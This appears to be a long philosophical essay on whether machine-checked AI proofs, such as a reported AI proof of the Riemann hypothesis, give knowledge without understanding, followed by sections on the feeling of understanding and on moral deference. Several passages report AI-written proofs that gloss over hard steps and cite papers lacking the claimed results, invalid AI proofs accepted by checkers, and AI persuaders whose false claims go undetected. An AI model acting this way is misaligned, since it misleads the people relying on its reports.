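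The knowledge thesis requires only that somebody understand why a theorem is true, because it would be hopeless to require this of everyone who knows the theorem. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston (1994) recalls learning as a graduate student that mathematicians freely cite theorems whose proofs they have not read. He was suspicious at first, but found that he could ask people, and they would either explain the proof or send him to someone who could. If this did not give him knowledge, few mathematicians know much outside their own specialties.

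Many complaints about the Riemann proof could mean either that the hypothesis is still in doubt or that it is known but not understood. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. One can agree with him and still be certain that the hypothesis is true. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports that Jordan Ellenberg, asked before the proof came out, said that a Lean proof of 20 billion tokens (small chunks of text) that nobody could read would not be a proof of the hypothesis for him. He might have meant that he would still doubt the hypothesis, or that he would be sure of it and still want a proof he could read.

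*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) grants that people can have "every reason to trust the certificate" of a machine-checked proof and still lack an illuminating account of why the result holds. It raises the concern that funders will decide they no longer need to pay for human understanding, which would be a bad decision even if every certificate were correct.

### Proof as a social process

The classic argument for understanding comes from a dispute about software. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, opposed the attempt to prove by formal logic that programs work. Its supporters wanted programming to be more like mathematics. De Millo and his colleagues replied that formal logic is not what convinces mathematicians either. A proof is a message, and people come to believe a theorem roughly as follows:

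1. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues. If nobody finds it interesting or believable, she thinks again.
2. She circulates a draft and sends it to a journal, where referees judge it.
3. Readers who believe it put it into their own terms, which often produces new proofs. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of a single theorem, the law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty.
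4. Other people generalize the theorem, use it and connect it with other fields. Hardly anyone understood Paul Cohen's technique of forcing in 1964, but others translated it into more familiar terms, and it became a routine topic for graduate students in set theory.

Formal verifications cannot begin this process because nobody can read them. People have to believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

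This is an argument about confidence, so it supports the knowledge thesis if it works. It shows that understanding a proof is one good way to find its mistakes, but there may be other ways. De Millo and his colleagues themselves mention that Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years. More recently, Conrad read Masullo's rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis for months and found it credible. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of these may be slips, but the group also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

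Mathematicians did not accept the Riemann proof on faith either. Dozens of people compiled it, compared their results and published what they found, which was a social process even though none of them understood the proof. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) had already replied similarly in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepting that proof is social but denying that formal verification conflicts with this.

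### The "dead end" argument

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three 1979 authors, apply their view to AI in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which discusses the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, 162 of them with Lean proofs. They call automated proving a dead end and say that an unreadable machine-made proof "fails to function as a proof at all". They give three arguments.

One reason understanding matters is that somebody has to check the definitions. Euler's formula says that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it gives 4. Euler had not thought of such solids, and mathematicians took another century to work out which ones the formula covers. An AI could likewise write a flawless proof about objects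 other than the ones we meant.

They also ask how proof checkers are themselves checked. They report that in 2026 Lean's kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A separate checker, nanoda, also missed the errors.

Finally, they suppose that the definitions and software are perfect, and ask what use it is to know that a proof exists if nobody can read it. A machine-checked proof conveys only whether it has been verified.

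The points about definitions and checkers do affect whether people know the theorems, and the failure of two checkers at once is worrying. But people could deal with both problems by reading the formal statement more carefully and writing better checkers, without understanding any of the proofs. On the last argument, people know the theorem but the knowledge is worth little, which is the goal thesis. DeMillo and Lipton even accept that Lean verification gives grounds for rational inference. They have a good case that OpenAI gave mathematicians a great deal of unpaid work, but they do not show that nobody knows the theorems it proved.

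### What proofs are for

Thurston thought mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He compared theorems without understanding to the printout of the first 10,000 primes that people make when they first get a computer, then find they didn't want. He thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth. People wanted to understand the proof "in addition to knowledge that the theorem is true", which, on this reading, they already had.

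Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay away, because Thurston was "cleaning it out", though he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed their departure on competition for credit and on his own papers, which recorded his conclusions in a style that newcomers found hard to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he wrote notes that tried to convey how he actually thought, and their mailing list grew to about 1,200 people.

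This is one man's explanation of why a field shrank, and there may have been other causes. But nobody doubted the theorems, so if he was right, a field with well-established results can still decline because too few people understand them.

Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, holds that mathematical knowledge lies in ordinary proofs rather than theorems. A review of his paper explains that he sees theorems mainly as labels for finding one's way among proofs, and that even a wrong proof can be a source of new concepts. M-Phi's *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* (2013) supports him by pointing out that mathematicians often prove theorems again. A second proof may remove lingering doubt, but doubt cannot explain a fiftieth proof of quadratic reciprocity.

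Rav's claim sounds like the knowledge thesis but better supports the goal thesis, because by "knowledge" he seems to mean the stock of methods and ideas that proofs contain. A wrong proof can add to that stock without giving anyone knowledge that its theorem is true.

### Reasons that do not rest on testimony

The most direct argument for the knowledge thesis is probably the one that De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, published after Alpöge's announcement. It can be set out like this:

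1. Proofs have a special place in mathematics because they give people reasons to believe a theorem that do not rest on testimony. In principle, anyone can go back and check a proof without trusting anybody else.
2. A proof can do this only if it is intelligible and shareable, so that people can grasp its ideas and pass them on.
3. The AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is neither.
4. So it does not justify belief in the way that a proof should.

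De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians can rely on them anyway, according to the usual explanation, because somebody could turn them into formal proofs. This makes formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-written formal proofs might lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal, one that includes understanding.

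The phrase "in principle" is a problem for this argument because someone could, in principle, check Alpöge's library by hand, applying the kernel's rules one at a time. No one could do so in practice, but mathematicians cannot check everything they rely on either. De Toffoli and Duede admit that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own fields. The printed proof of one widely used theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, runs to about 10,000 journal pages.

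Someone who runs a checker may also not be relying on testimony. Sutherland ran several checkers on the Riemann proof himself, so he did not take anyone's word that it passed. Duede and Davey argued in 2024 that people can know a theorem a priori when a transparent checker has accepted a proof too long for them to read. Duede can consistently hold both views if he thinks people know the Riemann hypothesis but do not yet have a proof of it in his new, more demanding sense of "proof". That would be an odd way of stating the goal thesis.

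Even if belief in a checked theorem rested on testimony, it could still be knowledge, as the student's belief about the square root of 2 is.

### Correctness without comprehension

People on the other side of the dispute mostly accept the goal thesis. In the same series of interviews, de Moura said that an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a great achievement if checks gave high confidence in it, even if nobody understood it at first. He expected researchers to divide the proof into parts and study them one by one. The Lean and Mathlib communities also said they looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new results.

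The main reason to accept a theorem nobody understands is that other people can use it. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, says that hundreds or even thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Once the hypothesis is proved, their conclusions are proved too, whether or not their authors ever open Alpöge's library. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through the literature deleting the word "if". This is true, but anyone who wants to apply one of these results needs to know whether the hypothesis is true.

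Testing for primes is a simple example. Michael Rabin's test checks a number against randomly chosen smaller numbers and has a tiny chance of declaring it prime when it isn't. Gary Miller had already shown that a similar test, which tries all the smaller numbers up to a certain limit, never makes this mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that the test needs. Someone who uses Miller's test benefits from DeMillo and Lipton's single bit without needing to know why the hypothesis is true.

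Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, whose interview also predates the proof, does mathematics because he wants to understand. He said a vast proof from an AI would not satisfy him, and he would ask the AI how it had solved the problem. He also said that people need rigorous proofs because their intuitions can be wrong, but that checking one's understanding with a proof is different from understanding itself. These views fit the goal thesis.

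### Generating proofs and digesting them

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao explains why the two theses were once so hard to separate. In the past, he says, the aims of mathematics tended to advance together. Solving a hard problem usually produced a new technique, which students learned and other people applied, so mathematicians could treat the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other aims. Tao expects this measure to fail once AI can solve problems without advancing those aims.

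Tao divides problem solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up generation and, with the help of proof assistants, verification. He thinks the later stages are harder to speed up. He also worries that AI's explanations will be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and these show readers where to slow down.

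Tao wrote this before the Riemann proof, and concluded that mathematicians should regard a proof as incomplete if nobody can explain it well, even after a proof assistant has accepted it. Verification comes second in his list, so a proof can pass that stage and still be incomplete because of a later one. His conclusion therefore need not be a statement of the knowledge thesis, though it could be read as one on its own. He has since said of the work of Alpöge and Claude that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, but mathematicians did learn from it that the hypothesis is true.

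### A proof that nobody has explained yet

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguishes proofs that people may not understand because they are badly explained from proofs so complicated that nobody could get through them in a lifetime. The knowledge thesis and the goal thesis can be tested on both kinds.

For its first few days, the Riemann proof was correct and could have been explained, but nobody had yet explained it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought that mathematicians working together could make it readable in under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Rubinstein's account explains the basic argument in 15 steps. A 73-page version by Jimmie Adriazola lists the steps that still have to be taken on trust. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis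 for humans*, which sets out the logical core of the argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

Root.cz describes one of the proof's central ideas as constructing objects that must be highly divisible although their size is limited. These requirements can conflict, as in the very simple case of a positive whole number divisible by 1,000, which cannot be smaller than 1,000. Readers who see how the proof uses this conflict are beginning to understand why the theorem is true.

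On the knowledge thesis, nobody knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true on 21 November, or until some reader first understood the argument. But people's reasons for believing the hypothesis hardly changed in those weeks. Sutherland already thought the chance of something odd in the proof was about zero. The explanations also depend on the formal proof for much of their credibility. A reader who found a gap in Holtz's six pages would presumably conclude that Holtz had left something out rather than doubt the hypothesis. It is more natural to say that people first knew the theorem was true and are now coming to understand why.

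Understanding can still provide some evidence. An expert who follows the argument might notice a wrong definition or a faulty step that the checkers accepted. This matters most when people disagree about the formal statement, as they do with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

So if a proof has passed checks as thorough as these, people can accept the theorem without waiting for an explanation. But they should not assume that an explanation will come unless someone makes the effort to work it out. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) points out that nothing in the training of AI provers favours a legible proof over an illegible one, because the main reward is the proof checker's verdict.

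Trying to understand a proof may be worthwhile even when the proof looks impossible to follow. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Radziwiłł condensed OpenAI's 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis into half a page.

### A proof too long for any life

A formal proof can be very long and still be understandable. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, note that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture expands to hundreds of millions of basic steps when the kernel checks it. At a thousand steps an hour, which they consider a generous pace, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 50 years for each hundred million. But Hales and Ferguson's strategy can be explained in a page. Litt's other case requires a proof that has no such summary.

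The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem may come close to a case of proof without understanding. The problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The 2016 computer proof took up about 200 terabytes, and rechecking it takes about two days on a computer cluster. As with the four-colour theorem, people know what the computer did and why that is enough to prove the result. But nobody can give a short reason why the colouring fails at 7,825, and perhaps there isn't one.

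Yu and Jia suspect that many AI proofs will be hard to summarize in this way, and cite results in logic showing that some proofs cannot be made much shorter within a given system. The Riemann proof, which Sernau and his colleagues cut by 99.6% in five days, counts against their suspicion, but one example does not show that every proof can be shortened like this. In practice it will often be hard to tell whether a proof has no summary or nobody has found one yet.

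If knowing a theorem required grasping why it is true, nobody could ever know a theorem whose only proof was too long for anyone to grasp. But people have known theorems before anyone could explain why they were true, so their knowledge cannot have depended on an explanation. A theorem whose proof is too long to grasp can pass the same checks, and if those checks were enough for knowledge in one case, they should be enough in the other.

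Readers of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may eventually notice a mistake that the checkers missed, but nobody will ever read the endless proof. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more before accepting its theorem, such as a statement simple enough to leave no doubt about its meaning, more checkers written by different people, and tests of whatever consequences people can calculate.

The goal thesis implies that mathematics would never reach its goal with a theorem whose proof nobody can understand, because no one could learn a method from the proof or adapt it to another problem. Litt said that such a proof would make him more confident of a conjecture he already believed, but would not change his life as a mathematician very much. People could still use the theorem as a premise, and they would know, for example, that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be coloured in the required way.

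## The feeling of understanding: how often it misleads

Someone who refuses to believe a machine's conclusion because she cannot follow the reasoning presumably thinks that arguments she can follow are safer to believe. But people can feel that they understand an argument that is wrong, and how much her refusal protects her depends on how often this happens.

### Kempe's mistake

Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was short and clear, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Like Appel and Haken, he removed a country from a minimal map, coloured the rest with four colours, and tried to show that a colour was always available for the missing country.

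Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it through only red and blue countries form a chain. Swapping red and blue throughout this chain never gives two adjacent countries the same colour. If the chain does not include the blue neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour blue, and the missing country can be red. If it does, the chain and the missing country form a closed loop that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of green and yellow countries starting at the green neighbour cannot cross this loop to reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping its colours turns the green neighbour yellow, and the missing country can be green.

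That argument is correct. Kempe then tried to extend it to a country with five neighbours, A to E, coloured red, blue, red, green and yellow in that order:

1. Look at the blue-green chain and the blue-yellow chain that start at B. If the first misses D or the second misses E, one swap makes blue available.
2. Otherwise the blue-green chain joins B to D. With the missing country it forms a loop that separates C from E, so the red-yellow chain from C cannot reach E. Swapping that chain turns C yellow.
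3. Similarly, the blue-yellow chain joins B to E and separates A from D, so the red-green chain from A cannot reach D. Swapping that chain turns A green.
4. The neighbours are now green, blue, yellow, green and yellow, so the missing country can be red.

Either swap would work alone. But the blue-green and blue-yellow chains can cross at a blue country, and then the swap in step 2 may turn some yellow countries in the blue-yellow chain red. This breaks the loop that step 3 relies on, so the red-green chain from A can reach D. If it does, the second swap turns D red, and the missing country cannot be red. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which the two swaps interfere.

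A reader who checks the swaps one at a time will find nothing wrong. A proof assistant would have stopped Kempe at step 3, because he would have had to prove that the loop was still there after the first swap. He could not easily have repaired the proof. According to *Supplement. The Four-Color Theorem*, George Birkhoff was still stuck in 1913 on the case of a five-sided country surrounded by five others.

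### Other proofs that convinced people

Kempe's theorem was true, but mathematicians have also published proofs of false theorems. In 1908 Josip Plemelj claimed to have solved one of the problems David Hilbert had set in 1900, by showing that differential equations of a certain kind always exist with prescribed behaviour around prescribed points. Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989. Wilhelm Grunwald published a proof of a false theorem in number theory in 1933, and George Whaples later published another incorrect proof of it. Shianghao Wang found a counterexample in 1948. Whaples knew the subject well enough to write his own proof, but he did not see that the theorem was false.

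It is hard to say how common such cases are. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, cites a 1972 estimate that half of all published proofs contain errors, and a 2013 study in which mathematics papers were not significantly less likely to need corrections than papers in other fields. But most errors in proofs are probably small, like the typos Laurel Appel found. Lists of famous failures also leave out the thousands of accepted theorems that nobody has had to withdraw. Mathematicians' acceptance of a proof is good evidence for its theorem, though not as good as it feels.

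Not understanding a proof can mislead people too. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a solution to an old problem about number systems. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) quotes a description of his paper as "written in the most horrible style that you can think of". Readers also presumed that he had inherited a gap from earlier work, so others proved the result again. One of them, Harold Stark, later reread Heegner's paper and concluded that it had only a very minor gap. Mathematicians had rejected an essentially correct proof for about fifteen years, partly because they found it hard to follow.

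When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Thurston recalls, experts quickly came to believe from its high-level ideas that it was basically correct, long before anyone could check the details. A referee then found a serious error, which took Wiles about a year to fix. The experts had judged the strategy well, but they had understood it without seeing that the proof was incomplete.

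### Mathematicians judging short proofs

In experiments, mathematicians have disagreed even about short arguments in subjects they know well. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a purported proof that the integral of 1/x is ln x, plus a constant. The mathematicians were told that it had been submitted to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal. The proof swaps a limit and an integral, which is not valid in general. The swap is valid here, but the proof includes no justification for it.

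Twenty-nine of the 109 judged the argument valid and 80 judged it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed everyone the objection about swapping the limit and the integral. More than 80% of each group thought the objection was reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the proof said it was not enough to make the argument invalid. Those who rejected the proof were more confident in their judgments than those who accepted it.

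Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, argued that the data are compatible with an objective standard, because the participants may have disagreed only about how much a proof has to spell out. None of them came to believe anything false, since the theorem is true and every mathematician knows it. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found a strong consensus among 94 mathematicians that typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they regarded as unusual.

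A smaller result is more worrying. Weber and colleagues report two studies in which a total of 20 mathematicians judged two short proofs in elementary number theory. Two mathematicians had chosen the proofs as clear examples, one valid and one with a gap. Only 14 of the 20 accepted the valid proof, and only 12 rejected the one with the gap. Mathematicians do better with blatant mistakes, but Kempe's error was a subtle gap. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an experiment in which mathematicians caught every proof that contained a clear error, while undergraduates caught about half.

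How people check proofs may be part of the explanation. Weber and colleagues describe a study in which eight mathematicians read short arguments and were unsure of a step on 77 occasions. They wrote out a proof of the step on 15 of these occasions, settled for an informal argument that left out significant details on 33, and tried examples, usually only a few, on 19. This is sensible when time is limited, but a reader who has tested a step on two examples may be as satisfied as one who has proved it. In the interviews reported in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians also evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or an undergraduate had written them.

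### The sense of understanding

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. He thought it often comes from overconfidence and hindsight bias. Once people have heard an explanation, the outcome seems to have been obvious all along, and they take this as a sign that the explanation is right. An astronomer who believed that the sun goes round the earth may have had just as satisfying a sense of understanding as one who knew that the earth goes round the sun.

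Trout's critics, such as Henk de Regt, replied that understanding a theory is more than a feeling and includes being able to use the theory. This view is close to Hills's account of understanding why, and it suggests that people should test their understanding by what they can do with it.

In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The students then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because many of them discovered that they could not explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less when students had to recall facts, describe a procedure or retell the plot of a film. Someone who tries to name the capital of Hungary finds out at once whether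 she knows it, but an explanation has no obvious end, so it is easy to stop early and think it is complete.

These were mostly students thinking about plumbing and zips, whereas a mathematician who has worked through a proof has studied it closely. But most people meet an argument by reading someone else's clear explanation, which doesn't require them to produce one. The feeling of understanding isn't random either. *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found that 38 mathematicians agreed very closely about which proofs of a single proposition were more explanatory. But mathematicians could agree that a proof explains its theorem well and all overlook the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that the proof is correct.

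### Philosophers and the order of questions

In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether people who think about ethics for a living are harder to mislead in their moral judgments. Their participants included more than 300 professional philosophers, as well as academics in other fields and people outside universities.

Some of the questions were about runaway trolleys. In one case a person can save five people by diverting a trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, she can save five only by pushing a man into its path. Many philosophers think pushing is worse, and some explain this by the doctrine of double effect, which says roughly that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of the two cases. People who considered the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two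 actions as equally bad. The effect was about as large among philosophers as among everyone else.

The philosophers also had to say whether they accepted the doctrine itself, and their answers depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases. This is more troubling than a shift in their verdicts, because the doctrine is the reason a philosopher would give for treating the cases differently. A philosopher who felt she understood why pushing was worse might have felt less sure of that reason if she had seen the cases in the opposite order.

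In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested framing. They used a well-known type of problem in which the same certain outcome is described either as saving 200 of the 600 people a disease threatens or as 400 of them dying. Philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Making them wait and think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who were familiar with the problem, had a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on the question were no less susceptible.

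Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that critics of philosophers' intuitions had tested only untrained people, and that trained philosophers probably pay closer attention to the details of a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results weaken this defence, at least for the cases they tested. Regina Rini replied that the test was unfair, because philosophers know the trolley cases so well that they are not doing the same task as everyone else. A philosopher may be recalling debates about the case while a lay person is judging it fresh. Joanna Demaree-Cotton pointed out that a real framing effect can change only a minority of answers, so most people's intuitions might be fairly reliable.

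Both replies have some force. Rini's suggests that philosophers might do better on new cases, though it is a little odd to expect experts to be least reliable on the examples they know best. Demaree-Cotton is probably right that order and wording don't change most moral judgments. Rewording a case won't make philosophers approve of torture for fun, for example. But people would want an AI's help mainly with close questions, where order and wording are most likely to make a difference.

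### Arguments written to be convincing

When a person writes a bad proof, it often looks bad. Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." He said AI-written arguments "will always look convincing". Ken Ono, who attended a 2025 meeting where mathematicians tested an OpenAI model, also acknowledged that its answers might be convincing but wrong.

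In June 2026, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. About thirty experts graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. But the referees repeatedly noticed that solutions handled routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who judges care by the amount of detail would be reassured by the routine steps. For a third batch, graded in October, the experts now scored correctness separately from exposition, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

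Human doubts about AI proofs can be just as misleading. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an early audit that seemed to find an error in one of the proofs. The software that extracted the text had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection made sense, and the altered formula even had a counterexample, but that formula was not in the proof.

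There is better evidence of how persuasive AI can be in arguments about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

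The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the persuader's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

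These results are limited evidence about moral arguments. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and an AI asked for an honest explanation might behave differently. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later among the people who answered again. But the results make it hard to treat being convinced by an AI as a sign that the AI is right.

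### What an explanation is worth

Suppose the woman wondering about farmed fish asks the AI to explain its reasoning. It gives her a short argument, and she finds it completely clear. How much that clarity should persuade her depends on how often bad arguments also seem clear to her.

Suppose that she initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good arguments seem clear to her nine times in ten. If bad ones seem clear only two times in ten, then once this argument seems clear, she should be about 82% confident that it is good (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.2). If the AI is so fluent that its bad arguments seem clear seven times in ten, she should be only about 56% confident (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.7). These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for moral arguments. But she would feel the same in both cases, so she can't use that feeling to tell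 which case she is in.

So demanding an explanation does not by itself make it safe to accept an AI's moral conclusion. It may even make things worse, if a plausible explanation convinces someone who would otherwise have doubted the conclusion. In the AI conformity experiment described earlier, recommendations swayed people more when they came with reasons.

An explanation is still useful, because it gives people something to test. Heawood could find Kempe's mistake because Kempe had written out his argument. Thurston urged mathematicians to make their proofs as clear and simple as possible so that any weakness would be easy to detect. If an AI gives only a verdict, or an argument too long to read, nobody can look for the weak step, and in ethics no proof-checking kernel can check the premises for them.

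The woman could start with Rozenblit and Keil's test by closing the chat, writing out the argument from memory and seeing where she gets stuck. Then she could apply the argument to other cases. If farming fish is wrong because of the pain it causes, the argument may not apply to farming mussels, which perhaps feel none, but may apply to catching wild fish that suffocate on deck. If she cannot say what it implies about these cases, she does not understand it yet. If it implies something she is sure is false, she has reason to doubt one of the premises. The order of cases swayed the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, so she should probably go through hers in a different order on another day.

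None of this would replace a proof assistant for an argument with a thousand steps, but it might tell her whether the general approach was any good. Kempe's readers were right to admire his strategy, which Appel and Haken later used to prove the theorem, but they should not have taken its clarity as a sign that the proof was finished.

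## Moral deference: taking a moral claim on another's word

People can test an explanation, but an AI may give only a verdict, or an argument that nobody can follow. People then have to decide whether to take its word. Philosophers have long argued about when to take a human adviser's word on moral questions. In an example from Hills, which Sliwa discusses at length, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realized that it raises moral questions. Rather than think them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

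Many people find this odd, though nobody would mind if Eleanor believed Fermat's Last Theorem because a number theorist friend told her it was true. Hills calls this the puzzle of pure moral testimony. If Eleanor could gain knowledge by trusting her friend, what is wrong with doing so?

Testimony is pure, in Hills's sense, when the speaker gives no reasons. Suppose Eleanor's deference is pure too, because she already knows the relevant facts about farms and animals. Howell adds that whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains her belief. If the friend's remark makes Eleanor think about slaughterhouses, and she comes to see for herself why eating meat is wrong, she is no longer deferring.

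Distrust of the friend does not seem to explain the oddity. Howell imagines having amnesia and discovering that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably believe it again. But if he had forgotten his moral views and discovered that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would seem strange to readopt that belief, even though he has no reason to think his former self was lying.

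In this debate, pessimists think there is something wrong with pure moral deference, and optimists defend it.

### Why pessimists object

Hills's own argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who believes a moral claim purely on another person's word does not thereby understand why it is true.
2. An action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
3. She can do that only if she understands why it is right.
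4. So when she acts on a moral claim that she has taken on trust, her action may be right, but it lacks moral worth.
5. Having moral understanding and using it is a moral ideal, so people who are able to develop it have good reason to work things out for themselves.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because somebody told him that he should. His motives may be good, but on her view his action still has no moral worth. Similarly, Eleanor might order lentils because she has been told that eating meat is wrong, and not because animals suffer. She will also be unable to say whether eating eggs is wrong.

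Howell doubts that people who defer act for the wrong reasons. In Howell's example, Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason, even though she learned from the priest that lying is wrong. Hills could reply that Sally still doesn't grasp what makes lying wrong. The disagreement is about whether "because it is wrong" is a good enough reason. It would be harsh to give Eleanor no credit for giving up something she enjoys because she thinks it is wrong.

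Even if Hills is right about moral worth, her conclusion is fairly modest. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, grants that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but argues that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. Ignoring her friend would not give Eleanor any understanding either. Hills makes a similar concession in her survey. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not try to copy her. Similarly, some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

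Robert Hopkins's view is stricter. He thinks people need a right to their moral beliefs, and have this right only if they are aware of the reasons why the beliefs are true. This right is nearly the opposite of Burge's entitlement, which requires no reasons. On Hopkins's view, Eleanor's friend may be offering her knowledge, but a moral requirement forbids her to take it. It is hard to see why there should be such a requirement, except that it would explain cases like Eleanor's.

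Howell thinks the fault lies in the person, not in her actions. Someone who knows little about opera can learn from an expert that *Aida* is a great work and still have no desire to hear it. Someone can likewise learn from others that suffering is bad and not care, which matters more. Howell describes Gary, who distrusts his own moral intuitions and looks up every moral question on a reliable app. Gary wants to do the right thing, which is a virtue, but his honesty and kindness, if he has any, don't affect his decisions. Eleanor's new belief may also be unconnected to her other beliefs, so that she doesn't notice when they conflict.

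Hills replies that a belief taken on trust need not be isolated in this way, and that someone who "just sees" that she should help the needy may not care much either.

These objections resemble the goal thesis about theorems, according to which people can know something and still lack what matters most about it. Hills and Howell both allow that Eleanor could gain knowledge from her friend. If they are right, an AI's word could give her knowledge too, provided the AI was reliable and she had no good reason to doubt it. Only Hopkins's requirement directly threatens premise 4 of the argument from computer proofs, the claim that nothing special to morality defeats the acceptance of a well-supported conclusion.

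### Finding someone worth believing
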